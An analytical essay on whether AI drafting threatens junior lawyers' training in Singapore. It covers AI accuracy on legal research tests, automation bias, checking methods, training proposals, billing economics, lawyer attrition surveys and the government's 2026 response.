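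The best recent measurements come from Vals AI's research test, in which the leading model answered 56% of the questions fully correctly by November 2026. An answer can fail this test for leaving out one required element even if everything in it is true, and looking up its citations wouldn't reveal the omission. If a lawyer's questions were as hard as the test's, she would have to find something missing or wrong in a little under half of that model's answers.

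### How often do people catch AI's errors?

In the global survey that Menon cited, 46% of workers said they critically evaluated AI output only rarely or sometimes. The figure for lawyers may well be lower, because many of those workers probably used AI for things that don't need much checking, while lawyers have a duty to check and can be severely punished for neglecting it. But people tend to flatter themselves when they describe their own habits. The survey also measures how often people try to check, not how many errors they would find.

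In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale. Each X-ray had a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
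|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists overcame a wrong suggestion more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, which supports Menon's premise that checking AI output requires the skills to do the work. But they still misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. They clearly knew how to read a mammogram, so the suggestion probably influenced them, which is automation bias rather than a lack of skill. The Minnesota law students who made strong drafts worse when they revised them with AI may have had the same problem.

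Moderate experience helped the radiologists very little. If law were similar, lawyers might need many years of practice to become much better at resisting a wrong answer, and firms couldn't expect third-year associates to do it reliably. It is very uncertain whether law is similar, because the study was small and lawyers can check an answer by reading the cited case, whereas radiologists have to judge the image themselves. Lawyers who take the time to read the case should catch far more errors than these radiologists did, at least when the error is in a source that the AI cited.

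When the suggestions were right, all three groups scored about 80%. A hospital whose AI was nearly always right would see almost no difference between its novices and its experts. A law firm could likewise struggle to tell which associates can check the AI's memos, because as long as the memos are good, all the associates will hand in much the same work.

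## Will lawyers still need to check AI as it improves?

Menon fears that lawyers will lose the ability to catch AI's mistakes. The most serious objection is that this loss may do clients little harm if a firm's AI writes nearly flawless memos. Clients may even benefit if lawyers' corrections were making the memos worse overall.

### Checking can make good work worse

A poor checker can make correct statements wrong as well as overlook mistakes, a possibility not included in the missed-errors model. In an invented example, an AI makes 1,000 statements and gets 100 wrong. A lawyer corrects half of the mistakes but makes 2% of the 900 correct statements wrong. That leaves 68 errors, 50 that she missed and 18 that she introduced, so the check was still well worth doing.

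With a better AI that gets only 20 statements wrong, she fixes 10 and spoils about 20, so the client ends up with about 30 errors instead of 20. She checks as well as she did before, but the client would be better off without her review.

Something similar has happened with physics tests. According to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six sets of questions that developers use to compare AI models and found flaws in all six, including errors in the answer keys. In many cases the AI had solved the problem correctly and the key was wrong, so anyone who relied on the key would have marked a correct answer as wrong.

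AI is also helping with mathematical problems that people have long been unable to solve. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. The paper's own findings are less favorable to AI.

There is less evidence about law. *The Legal Profession in Transition* (Bell, 2026) mentions a computer-science lecturer who used AI agents to win a case against real lawyers in Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears employment disputes. The lecturer may simply have had the better case. AI also outscored lawyers on legal research in 2025, but such tests grade the answers that lawyers and AI write and don't measure how well either finds mistakes in someone else's draft.

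Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, told law teachers in April 2026 that programs for routine judicial decisions "will be, if they are not already, as reliable as human judges" (*Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*). He offered no test results. In his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* that August, he acknowledged that most countries had not yet created the dedicated models this would need, or had not tested them for reliability and bias.

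In November 2026, the leading model on the harder legal research test still left something out or got something wrong on more than 40% of the questions, so someone competent needs to check its work. The objection is about what happens if that figure falls to 2%, which nobody can rule out during the career of a lawyer who joined the profession in 2026.

### Can software do the checking?

Software can already do the clerical checks. A citation checker scans a document for citations, looks up each one in a legal database, and checks that the case names match. It can then search the judgment for the quoted words and flag cases that a later court has overruled. A simple program can do all this without generative AI, so it won't invent anything itself.

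Such a program would have caught the invented cases in both Singapore disputes, including the one that combined a real name with another case's citation. It will wrongly flag real judgments that aren't in its database. It also can't check whether a genuine quotation supports the argument.

A firm can give a second AI the memo and the judgments, and ask whether each passage supports the sentence that cites it. It can also have the second AI research the question without seeing the memo, and compare the two lists of authorities. This might reveal a missing case, which no citation checker can do. Singapore's courts don't accept a second AI tool as verification, but it could still catch many mistakes before a lawyer sees the draft.

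A second AI will catch fewer of the first one's errors if both systems make the same mistakes. Suppose the first AI gets four statements in 100 wrong and the second usually catches three quarters of errors. If the second is equally likely to catch any of the four, one gets through on average. But if two of the four come from an outdated rule that both systems have learned, at least two will get through, however good the second AI is at catching the others.

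AI models from different companies share weaknesses, at least with images. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, every model failed the same 62% of the counting questions and the same 28% of the visual reasoning questions. If failures were independent, ten models that each failed half the questions would all fail the same one only about once in a thousand questions. Legal research differs greatly from counting objects in a picture, so these percentages don't carry over. But legal AI tools are also trained on much of the same public text and may search the same databases, so they may share weaknesses too.

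Both AIs may also get the same incomplete facts from the same lawyer. If the junior advising the builder doesn't mention his threat to walk off the site, both may give her an excellent answer about consideration and agree completely. A good enough AI would ask about threats, as a good partner would. Until AI does so reliably, Bell is right that the quality of its output partly depends on the user's skill and existing knowledge.

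Another quick check is to ask the same AI the question again in different words. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tried this with 21 models, partly on school-level mathematics problems. The median model got about 94% of the problems right in their original wording, but it got 18% of those wrong in at least one other wording. That share ranged from 8% to 82% across models. Of the problems it got wrong in the original wording, the median model got 64% right in at least one other wording.

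So rewording reveals many errors, but it also casts doubt on many correct answers. A rough estimate from combining the medians is that, out of 100 problems, about 17 right answers would change to wrong ones in some wording, and about four wrong answers would change to right ones. Someone then has to decide which answer to believe. Going with the majority doesn't solve this, because a majority of wordings gave the right answer in only 28% of the cases where the original wording had failed. In a legal memo, whoever decides needs the research and reasoning skills that Menon thinks lawyers may lose.

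### Lapses behind a high average

Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested how consistently AI models do easy tasks. They wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. They scored 100% when one correct answer in several tries was enough, so they could solve the problems but didn't do so every time.

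Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The researchers also built each group around a question that at least one AI model had got wrong, so these models would probably do better on randomly chosen easy questions. And 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, which matters little in a research memo. Extra reasoning helped much more with text.

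Still, a firm can't rely on checking only the difficult memos if AI sometimes fails at easy tasks. Menon gave in-house lawyers a similar warning in April. The weaker models in the Google test had much larger gaps, up to 80 percentage points, so firms that use cheaper AI models may need to check more of their work.

However, these findings give little support to Menon's claim about skills. Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that people can answer without expertise, so a lawyer doesn't need years of research practice to notice the mistakes. Such mistakes are a reason to keep a careful human reader and to worry about automation bias, but they would be a reason to preserve foundational skills only if AI makes similar mistakes in legal reasoning.

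### Does legal responsibility require a skilled checker?

Murali Pillai, Singapore's Senior Minister of State for Law, told a legal technology festival in September that the critical distinction is between assistance and responsibility. AI can assist, he said, but the lawyer "remains answerable for what is filed, argued or advised" (Pillai, 2026, *From Foundation to Frontier*). He said Menon holds the same view.

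This accurately describes a lawyer's duties in 2026, but it doesn't show that her check will do any good. The law can hold her responsible for a memo she can't improve, in which case she may want insurance more than research practice. If she knows the AI is more reliable than she is, taking responsibility for the client's interests may mean leaving its answer unchanged.

The law may even penalise lawyers who don't rely on AI. In July 2026 a British taskforce that Vos chairs published a legal statement on liability for harm caused by AI. One of the three questions it addresses is when professionals will be liable for failing to use AI to protect their clients. If AI becomes clearly better than lawyers at some task, a lawyer who overrides it without a good reason could be accused of negligence.

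### Questions without an answer key

In formal verification, a computer checks every step of a proof, so mathematicians can trust the Navier–Stokes results without following the argument themselves. No comparable check exists for most legal advice, and some legal questions have no single right answer.

Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, used bail as an example in his February 2026 speech *The year that was*. A judge in that state must address four concerns and consider 22 listed matters when deciding whether to grant bail. The law accepts some risk, so a judge hasn't necessarily made a mistake if someone released on bail commits a crime. No one can find out whether a person kept in jail would have offended if released. Even if an AI could predict reoffending better than any judge, its prediction wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

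Lawyers face similar questions when they advise a client on whether to settle or accept a risky clause. Deciding whether the AI answered such a question correctly is itself a legal judgment, and someone without legal training can only trust its answer.

This reply, though, is stronger for judges and senior lawyers than for juniors, because much of the routine work does have an answer that nearly all lawyers would accept. When a question has no answer key, it is also harder to establish whether lawyers or AI judge it better, so the lack of one doesn't show that lawyers do.

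A better reason to preserve the skill is that someone has to find out whether the AI is reliable. It took experts to discover that the physics answer keys were wrong, and practising attorneys to write the questions for the 2026 legal research test. Someone also has to notice if the AI's performance slips after an update or a new statute makes its answers out of date. But the profession might need only a few hundred people for this, not every lawyer who signs a memo, and they would still have to learn the work somehow.

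### Will clients pay for a lawyer who understands the advice?

Vos argues that people will need other people to explain machines' conclusions, because machines reach them in seconds while people take much longer to understand and accept them. He doesn't expect lawyers to survive by being more accurate than machines.

Menon also told the law teachers that clients now commonly bring law firms an answer from AI and ask a lawyer to confirm that it is correct, for less than they would once have paid for the advice. These clients are paying for the check, so a lawyer who can't do it has little to sell them. This makes Menon's warning more pressing in the short run.

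A client whose lawyer has confirmed the AI's answer 50 times in a row will presumably stop paying for the check. Vos himself thinks people will accept machine-made decisions once they prove at least as reliable as human ones, and notes that eBay resolves 90% of its 60 million disputes a year without human intervention. The American Arbitration Association is more cautious, and has a human arbitrator review each draft decision by its AI arbitrator for small construction disputes.

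People may not always explain the law better than AI, either. Law professors usually preferred AI's explanations of contract law to their colleagues'. A lawyer may still have an advantage with a frightened or angry client, but she gains it by dealing with people, not by checking authorities.

### Where the judges and ministers disagree

Vos and Bell have exchanged views on AI since 2022, and they differ over how much reassurance human checking provides. Vos's first rule is that lawyers must not use any of AI's work without human checking. He calls the usual argument from hallucinations "entirely flawed", because a lawyer who files false material deserves the blame whether it came from a pupil or a machine. He also warns against "illogically holding AI to a different standard" from people.

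Bell dislikes the assurance that there will always be "a human in the loop". He says the phrase makes the human sound like a bit player and refers to one person rather than a group of professionals who learn from each other. He also doubts that legal aid offices have enough staff to verify what AI produces. Vos foresees a similar problem in court, where pressures of time and money will lead a judge faced with 1,000 AI-generated decisions to approve them. His first rule seems unlikely to hold under those pressures.

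Bell has also quoted a warning by Stephen Gageler, Australia's Chief Justice, that AI is "outstripping human capacity to assess" its risks and rewards. Gageler's remarks on litigation are more relevant to checking AI's work. He said that judges have become "human filters" for competing machine-generated arguments, and suggested that this is unsustainable. Vos has also seen cases increase, but he regards this as better access to justice and wants courts to use AI to deal with it. If Gageler is right, even judges who keep their skills won't have time to use them properly.

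Malaysia's Chief Justice, Wan Ahmad Farid, objects to relying on AI for reasons that have little to do with errors. He told a legal education conference in April that people lose a part of themselves when they outsource their thinking, and that "efficiency is for machines", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Don't outsource thinking to AI, says CJ* (2026). Vos, by contrast, wants lawyers and judges to embrace AI wholeheartedly because it makes their work cheaper and faster. Making AI more accurate wouldn't address Wan Ahmad Farid's objection, but his objection also gives clients no reason to pay for a slower lawyer.

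Pillai comes closest to accepting the case against Menon's warning, but he rejects its conclusion. He concedes that a machine "probably does better and faster" at some of the work that trains lawyers, but says young lawyers should do it anyway if that is how they develop judgment. Vos expects legal research to become a smaller part of the job and is confident that the profession will find another way to teach analysis.

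Menon's January warning depends more on AI's errors than these other views do, because the harm he described was lawyers becoming less able to check its accuracy. In April he went further and said that humans must never relinquish their own judgment, according to SCCA, the association of in-house lawyers he was addressing. That principle would apply even if AI were reliable. But if AI becomes more accurate than the lawyers who use it, a lawyer who insists on her own judgment will sometimes give her client worse advice. Menon's January call for lawyers to "remain in control of AI" doesn't settle what she should do in that case.

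## How could young lawyers be trained, and who would pay?

If juniors stop learning through routine client work, firms will have to give them practice another way. Menon and others have suggested several methods, most of which require little spending on software but a lot of lawyers' time. Clients may no longer be willing to pay for that time.

### Doing the task by hand first

Menon's main proposal is deliberate friction, which means having juniors do some tasks without AI. In one version, a junior researches and writes her own memo, asks an AI tool for a memo on the same question, and compares the two. Writing her own memo gives her practice she would miss if AI wrote it for her. By comparing them, she can see what she missed, and she may be less inclined to accept a polished answer if she has already reached her own.

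The evidence for this is indirect. The programmers who learned Trio without AI scored higher on the quiz, but they never compared their work with an AI's. The Minnesota law students with strong drafts tended to make them worse when revising with AI, so a junior should probably keep the two memos separate and justify each change she makes to her own.

Firms may also struggle to enforce the rule. Many people in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study used AI when they weren't supposed to, even though no client was waiting. Menon has warned against measuring junior lawyers by AI benchmarks that they can't reach. If a partner compares a junior's ten hours with the AI's ten minutes, the junior will know that the partner thinks she is slow.

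Young lawyers don't need to do everything by hand. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Finding Sustainable Solutions* (2026) reports that lawyers at the profession's July 2026 symposium suggested defining the competencies that juniors should acquire independently. Judging by the builder's memo, those should include reading judgments and identifying the legal question, but not looking up citations.

### AI that coaches without giving answers

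A firm can also instruct an AI tool to give hints and ask questions but withhold the answer. If a junior is stuck on the builder's claim, the tool might ask her why the customer agreed to pay more, instead of telling her to look up duress. She still has to do the thinking but is less likely to waste an afternoon on the wrong area of law.

Pupils who used a tutor like this in the Turkish school trial learned about as much as those with a textbook. The tutor relied on solutions and common mistakes that the researchers had supplied. A law firm would need a senior lawyer to write those for each exercise, which is feasible for an old matter but not for a live one whose answer nobody knows yet. The coach's main advantage over a partner is that young lawyers can use it at any hour and repeat a question as often as they need.

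### Finding planted errors

Juniors can practise checking memos that contain deliberate mistakes. Tong said in *Closing Address by Minister for Law*, at the July symposium, that Stanford already asks law students to critique AI-generated legal advice, find the errors and test the reasoning. A supervisor can take a sound memo and attribute a dissenting judge's words to the majority, or delete the leading case. Deleting a case is easy, and it gives juniors practice at spotting omissions, which are the hardest errors to notice in real work.

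Some of the memos should contain no errors. Otherwise, the junior learns to keep looking until she finds one, which is a bad habit when reviewing a good AI's work. For the same reason, her score should count the correct statements she wrongly changed as well as the errors she missed.

Exercises like this build the skill of checking, but a junior who knows she is being tested will be unusually alert. To address automation bias, the firm would have to plant errors without warning, much as airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Someone would have to make sure the planted errors never reach a client.

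The method's main weakness is that juniors practise only on the mistakes their supervisors thought of. A firm could fix this by saving the real errors its lawyers find in AI memos and reusing them in the exercises.

### Simulated practice

Simulation gives juniors experience they can't easily get on real cases. In 2025 the law firm Three Crowns and CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, announced an AI platform for practising cross-examination. According to the announcement, which Menon quoted, users would practise in realistic scenarios based on different sets of facts and then receive detailed feedback. He gave no results from the platform's use.

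Young advocates were losing chances to speak in court long before AI could draft a memo, and the platform mostly addresses that older problem. Menon said that disputes have become larger and more complex, so clients who pay high fees usually want a senior lawyer to run the case. London's Commercial Court, for instance, described its typical claim as "well in excess of £1 million" in 2005 and "generally well above £5 million" two decades later.

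Cross-examination isn't among the foundational skills on Menon's list either. Practising it will teach a junior to handle a witness and know the documents well, but she could become good at it and still miss the leading case in a research memo. As another way to give young litigators practice, Tong has suggested that they ordinarily argue certain simpler or lower-value cases themselves.

### Feedback from a senior lawyer

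Tong told the symposium about the first time a draft letter of his came back covered in red corrections. His mentor said he could now send out his letter, and Tong replied, "It's not even my letter." He thinks the experience made him a better lawyer. But a junior who sees only the corrections may not understand the reasons for them, and so may not know what to do differently in the next letter.

Two teams in a hackathon before the symposium proposed ways to address this problem. One suggested an AI tool that turns a senior lawyer's revisions into structured feedback explaining the reasoning behind them. However, the AI would have to guess the senior lawyer's reasons, and could teach the junior a rule the senior lawyer doesn't believe in. The other team suggested that supervisors and juniors agree on expectations at the start of an assignment, check in during it, review the finished work and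 track the junior's progress over time.

Any such scheme depends on the supervisor. Tong agreed with Menon that good lawyers aren't automatically good mentors, and said that medicine puts considerable thought into preparing doctors to teach. Menon has also suggested reverse mentoring, in which juniors help their seniors with AI. Busy partners would then get some benefit from the time they spend mentoring.

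### One week for a first-year associate

These methods work better together. Suppose a firm is handling the builder's claim and the advice isn't due until the following week. The hours below are illustrative.

| Day | What the associate does | Her hours | Partner's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | Lists what she would ask the client, then researches and writes a memo without AI | 10 | 0 |
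| Wednesday | Gets an AI memo on the same facts, lists every difference and reads the sources to settle each one | 2 | 0 |
| Thursday | Checks a memo on another question, in which the partner may have planted errors | 1 | 0.5 |
| Friday | Goes through the week's work with the partner | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On Wednesday, the associate might find that her memo cites four cases and the AI's cites those four and eight more. She has to read the eight she didn't cite. Perhaps six add nothing, one is better than anything she found, and one doesn't support the AI's claim about it. She learns that her search missed a useful case and that the AI can misstate one, and the client gets better advice than either memo contained.

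If she misses a planted error on Thursday, the partner tells her it exists and gives her ten more minutes, to see whether she lacks the skill or just wasn't looking carefully.

On Friday, the partner asks why the customer agreed to pay more. Neither memo covers this, because the question wasn't on Monday's list and nobody had asked the builder. The builder had threatened to walk off the site, and comparing the two memos would never have revealed that.

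A firm with 20 first-year associates could test whether the exercise works by starting ten of them on it, chosen at random, six months before the others. It could then give all 20 a new problem to solve without AI and a memo to check.

### Who pays for the other nine hours?

Under hourly billing, a client pays for the time a task takes, including any time the junior spends learning how to do it. In the following illustration, the firm charges S$300 an hour for a junior's work, and the client won't pay for research that AI could have done.

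| | Hours the junior works | Hours the client pays for | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior does the research, before AI | 10 | 10 | S$3,000 |
| AI does the research, junior checks it | 1 | 1 | S$300 |
| Junior does it by hand as training | 10 | 1 | S$300 |

Before AI, the firm didn't have to decide to train juniors because they learned through billable work. The junior got ten hours of practice writing a memo for a client, and the firm earned S$3,000. Now nine of those hours would go unbilled, so someone has to decide that the practice is worth having.

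The cost of those nine hours depends on what the junior would otherwise have done. The firm loses S$2,700 if she could have billed them to another client, but only her pay if she had no other work. A first-year lawyer at a top local firm can earn more than S$100,000 a year, according to Singapore Law Watch. At 2,000 working hours, that is about S$50 an hour, or S$450 for the nine hours, not counting overheads. Training is therefore cheapest when AI has left juniors with little to do, although a firm may then prefer to hire fewer of them.

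The full week's exercise leaves 12.5 of the associate's hours unbilled. If she did it monthly, it would take 150 of her hours and 12 of a partner's each year. Her hours would cost S$7,500 in pay or up to S$45,000 in lost fees. Lawyers expect AI to save each of them 190 hours a year, according to Ramanathan (2025), writing for Thomson Reuters, an AI vendor. If they are right, AI will free up more than enough time for the training, though firms may not use it for that.

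Hourly targets discourage this training. If a firm judges associates by the hours they bill, the 150 training hours count against them, even though they were told to do the training. Firms could fix this by counting training hours towards the target. The Law Society of Singapore's *Infographic Highlights of the Sustainability Report* (2026) says that firms may need to rethink how they bill juniors' time and evaluate their performance to improve early careers.

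Fixed fees would also help. A firm that charges S$3,000 for the memo however long it takes can have AI do the work and keep the S$2,700 it saves, or spend some of it on training. In a Wolters Kluwer survey that Menon cited in April, 62% of legal departments believed that AI would make hourly billing significantly less common. But he also expected AI to push fees down. A rival that trains nobody could offer the same memo for S$1,000, and few clients will pay three times as much to fund a firm's training.

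### Why firms train too little

Firms might pay for the training if it made juniors more valuable to them later. The economist Gary Becker explained in *Human Capital* (1964) why they often won't. He distinguished specific training, which makes a worker more productive only at the firm that provides it, from general training, which makes her more productive at other firms too. Legal research and drafting are general skills, while using a firm's own templates is a specific one.

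Suppose the year of exercises costs the firm S$7,500 and raises an associate's value to any law firm by S$5,000 a year. The training pays for itself within two years. But a rival that spent nothing on it can offer her almost S$5,000 a year more, and her own firm must match the offer or lose her. Either way, the firm that paid for the training gets little of the benefit. In Becker's model, trainees therefore pay for general training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn. If they can't or won't accept lower wages, firms provide too little training.

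Junior lawyers in Singapore may be reluctant to accept lower pay in exchange for training. In the 2025 survey of new lawyers, half of those considering leaving their jobs cited better pay elsewhere as a reason, and 23% cited a lack of guidance or mentorship. Menon has noted that international firms can pay juniors significantly more than domestic ones, at least in the first few years. A local firm that cut salaries to fund training could lose its best applicants.

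Becker's argument is strongest if rivals can easily see how skilled an associate is. They often can't, especially if she produces good memos with AI as everyone else does. Her own firm knows more about her ability, so it may be able to keep her without paying her full value. A firm also suffers when work is badly checked, and it needs future partners. It therefore has reasons to pay for some training, though probably less than would be best for the profession.

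Clients also benefit from firms' training when associates leave to become their in-house counsel, so it is reasonable to ask clients to share the cost. But a single client has no more reason to volunteer than a single firm does. Becker's argument therefore supports funding some of the training across the whole profession.

### How many young lawyers leave?

A firm gains less from training associates who are more likely to leave. Menon reported in July 2025 that about 60% of the new lawyers surveyed in 2024 and 2025 said they were likely to leave legal practice within five years. Moving to a government legal job did not count as leaving practice.

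In the past, about 40% of lawyers left law firms within five years, fewer than the 60% of new lawyers who expect to, even though the 40% includes moves to government jobs. The figure comes from *Improving Work Conditions for Legal Professionals*, a written reply to Parliament in which Tong (2026) said that about six in ten lawyers remained in law firms after five years and four in ten after ten years, and that these rates were stable from 2015 to 2024.

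The new lawyers may be overestimating how soon they will leave, or they may be less attached to practice than their predecessors. Tong's figures can't settle this, because anyone who had reached five years in practice by 2024 had joined by 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Stable rates over a decade can also hide a bad year. In 2021, 538 lawyers left private practice without renewing their practising certificates, 30% more than the year before, according to The Online Citizen's *Lawyers describe suicidal thoughts, court humiliation and denied medical accommodation* (2026).

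Even the 60% retention rate overstates how many associates a firm can expect to keep. Tong's figures include everyone who is still in practice, even associates who moved to a rival two years after joining the firm that trained them.

### A third, or eight people?

In April 2026, Menon told newly admitted lawyers that about a third of them had said they were likely to leave the profession entirely within three years. In July, Tong said that only eight of 289 respondents, or under 3%, intended solely to leave the profession. The two figures count the answers to the same question in different ways.

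Tong explained how in his reply to Parliament in May. The Singapore Academy of Law asked new lawyers what they were likely to do within three years and let them choose more than one answer. The options included staying where they were, moving to another firm, going in-house and leaving the profession. Of the 289 respondents who had jobs, 85 (29%) chose leaving the profession, but only eight of them chose that option alone.

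Menon's version makes the new lawyers sound more determined to leave than they were, because 77 of the 85 also chose an option that would keep them in the profession. But Tong's figure of eight counts only those who had ruled out everything else, and someone who ticks both "in-house" and "out of the profession" may well end up leaving. Nearly three in ten of those surveyed were considering leaving, but the survey can't tell us how many will.

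In July, Tong also said the one-in-three headline was about lawyers who expected to leave their current *firm*. That doesn't match what Menon said in April or Tong's own reply in May. The figure that made the news was a different one, though a firm deciding whether to train someone would also want to know how many lawyers expect to leave their firm.

### Is AI the main threat to training?

Young lawyers in Singapore had poor training and reasons to leave before AI could do their work. In 2022, the Law Society commissioned a study of why lawyers leave, and the consultancy Anthro Insights collected 855 survey responses and 31 interviews. The Law Society of Singapore (2026) reports that lawyers leave their firms mainly because of workplace culture, and leave the profession because of sustained harm to their mental well-being. Some in the profession think this puts too much weight on culture.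 In *A Deeper Look at the Legal Exodus*, Yuen Thio (2026) calls the popular focus on toxic workplaces incomplete.

The study found that juniors specialise too early, depend heavily on a single supervisor and don't feel safe enough to learn from their mistakes. One senior lawyer said new lawyers are "thrown in, basically," and interact too little with other lawyers to learn quickly.

AI was not among the five themes from the interviews, which were billable hours, courts, law schools, well-being and workplace culture. This is only weak evidence that AI doesn't matter, because the study began before most firms had AI tools and was about why lawyers leave rather than how well they learn. According to The Online Citizen, the full report does argue that the goals of legal education may need to be rethought as AI takes over the routine work from which juniors once learned.

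Formal mentoring was also rare before AI arrived. Only about one in ten respondents to a 2023 survey of young lawyers had taken part in a structured mentorship programme, according to Menon (2026), in *Speech by Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon at the Legal Profession Symposium 2026*. Many of the others may still have had guidance from a helpful boss. More programmes might not help much. The Law Society study found that formal schemes consistently underperform because they separate guidance from actual work, and it recommends that senior lawyers teach juniors on live cases instead.

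The pandemic disrupted training and left young lawyers more isolated, according to the Singapore Academy of Law's *Focus Group Discussions Report on Culture, Business of Law, and Technology* (2025). Tong thinks that juniors still miss some learning when they work from home, such as hearing how a senior lawyer talks to a client on the way back from court.

AI therefore did not cause these older problems, but it could make them much worse. A neglected junior used to get ten hours of practice on a memo, even if nobody explained her mistakes. Clients paid for that practice, and it limited the damage from bad supervision. If AI writes the memo, she gets an hour of checking, and still nobody explains her mistakes.

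Firms could use the time AI saves to supervise juniors better, but there is some reason to doubt that they will. In *Future @ Work 2026*, a survey report by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the legal sector put technology ahead of workforce development more heavily than any other sector, and leaned the most towards short-term planning.

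## What has Singapore done in response?

If law firms left to themselves train juniors too little, the government and the profession's shared institutions could provide some of the missing training. During 2026 Singapore set up a committee, published a guide to generative AI, expanded several training schemes and promised a council on AI. Most of these measures teach lawyers to use AI or train them in skills such as advocacy and client management. Very few give juniors practice in research and drafting, and none of those announced in 2026 requires law firms to provide it.

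### The committee

Menon announced the Future of the Legal Profession Committee (FLPC) in the same speech as his warning. Its members come from the Singapore Academy of Law (SAL), the Law Society, the in-house lawyers' association, the universities, the courts, the Ministry of Law and the Attorney-General's Chambers, according to Tabla (2026).

Official accounts differ on who leads the committee. In May, the Minister for Law told Parliament that he and the Chief Justice co-chaired it and that it was formed in December 2025. In July, Menon named three different co-chairs: Justice Hri Kumar Nair of the Court of Appeal (not Sushil Nair, the next Chief Justice), Deputy Attorney-General Valerie Thean, and Luke Goh, the ministry's permanent secretary. In Menon's more detailed account, the Chief Justice and the minister lead a steering committee that guides the three co-chairs.

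The government put Menon's question to the committee early on. In *Response Speech by Minister for Law and Second Minister for Home Affairs*, Tong (2026) asked Parliament on 2 March how a young lawyer develops judgment "if the AI performs the basic tasks". He said the process of reading cases and drafting memos matters as much in legal training as the outcome, and that the committee would study some of these issues.

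It has a lot else to study. By April the steering committee's priorities included Singapore's competitiveness as a legal hub and the sustainability of legal careers, as well as AI's impact on practice and education. In July Menon described three of the committee's workstreams:

- Business and Leadership Skills will develop programmes and shared frameworks for supervising and developing staff.
- Bridging Legal Education and Industry will set up regular feedback between law schools, employers and the Singapore Institute of Legal Education, which oversees bar training and lawyers' continuing education.
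- Sustainability and Wellbeing will rethink how firms structure, supervise and value legal work.

All three could help juniors learn. Better supervisors would explain more mistakes, and a firm that valued work differently might count training hours towards an associate's target. But Menon presented them mainly as ways to address poor mentoring and stress, which were problems before AI.

### The Ministry of Law's guide

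On 6 March 2026 the Ministry of Law published a guide to generative AI for the legal profession. The guide is not binding and is meant for anyone who handles legal work, including paralegals and law students, and for companies that supply the tools. The ministry revised it after a consultation in September 2025 that drew feedback from more than 20 organisations and other interested parties.

The guide has three principles: professional ethics, confidentiality and transparency. Lawyers remain responsible for all their work, however they produced it. They must protect client data, for instance by checking whether a tool's provider stores what they type. They should also consider telling clients about their use of AI, particularly if it is substantial or affects the cost.

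The checklist on accuracy is more relevant to Menon's warning. The Ministry of Law advises firms to have people "with requisite expertise" verify AI output. These reviewers should confirm that the sources are authoritative and the cases are still good law, and check that the analysis is complete, including any unusual clauses or jurisdiction-specific requirements. The ministry asks for more than the courts do, because the courts' own list of checks doesn't include looking for what the AI left out.

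A firm can follow this advice only if someone there knows the area of law well enough to notice a missing case. In 2026 that person is usually a partner who learned to research without AI, and the checklist doesn't cover how the firm will replace her.

To improve accuracy, the ministry recommends training staff in prompt engineering (writing instructions that get better results from AI) and building a library of prompts for common tasks. It also wants lawyers to use AI in ways that keep "core legal skills and independent judgment central to legal practice". Menon would agree with this goal, but firms still have to work out how to meet it.

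Tong (2026), in *Written Reply by Minister of Law Mr Edwin Tong SC*, told Parliament in May that the ministry had chosen a guide over regulations because it didn't want to discourage innovation while AI is still advancing. That is a sensible reason not to write detailed rules about the tools, which change every few months, but a weaker reason not to regulate training. Requiring junior lawyers to research a few questions a year without AI wouldn't stop anyone from building or buying an AI product.

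### Training for practising lawyers

In his April speech to newly admitted lawyers, Menon listed what the profession was doing to prepare them. SAL had written practical AI guides with Microsoft and run hands-on clinics to go with them. It had also partnered with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy, to expand AI training under a national AI fluency programme. According to SCCA's *Government partners with industry to roll out AI training*, in-house lawyers have their own training through an association with around 700 members.

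Other schemes are broader. Menon called SAL's Junior Lawyer Professional Certification Programme the first structured, skills-based programme designed specifically for junior lawyers. Judges and senior practitioners contribute to the programme, which covers legal innovation, the business of law, client management, and specialised subjects in disputes and corporate work. Menon didn't name research or drafting as subjects, though the specialised courses may well include some of both.

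SAL was also piloting LexLearn, a subscription that gives its members unlimited access to many of its courses, and those of the Singapore Mediation Centre, at no additional cost. This removes one obstacle to training, but probably not the largest, because a free course still takes up an associate's time. In the week-long training example, almost all the cost came from hours that the associate and the partner couldn't bill.

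The Legal Industry Framework for Training and Education (LIFTED) maps the competencies that lawyers should have at each stage of their careers, but does not provide training in them. Lawyers at the July symposium suggested defining the competencies that juniors should acquire independently, and LIFTED would be an obvious place to list them.

The most promising scheme may be the Young Independent Counsel Scheme, which Menon presented as training in advocacy. Young lawyers in the scheme assist the court on novel and complex legal issues, and the courts have extended it to cases before the Court of Appeal and the Appellate Division of the High Court. These lawyers presumably have to research a question that no earlier case has settled, form a view and defend it before judges who know the area. AI tools also tend to do worse on novel questions, as Menon has pointed out, so the lawyers will find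 it harder to hand the thinking over to them. But only a small number of cases need such help, so the scheme can't replace everyday practice for a whole cohort.

### What the government subsidises

In May, Tong replied to Andre Low, a member of Parliament, who had asked whether AI was easing junior lawyers' workload or making burnout worse. Tong described legal research and document review as "rote tasks" that AI can do in minutes, freeing nearly 240 hours a year for strategy and advocacy. He also agreed with Low that document review and manual research are "traditional formative experiences", and said that the way lawyers build their foundation must therefore change.

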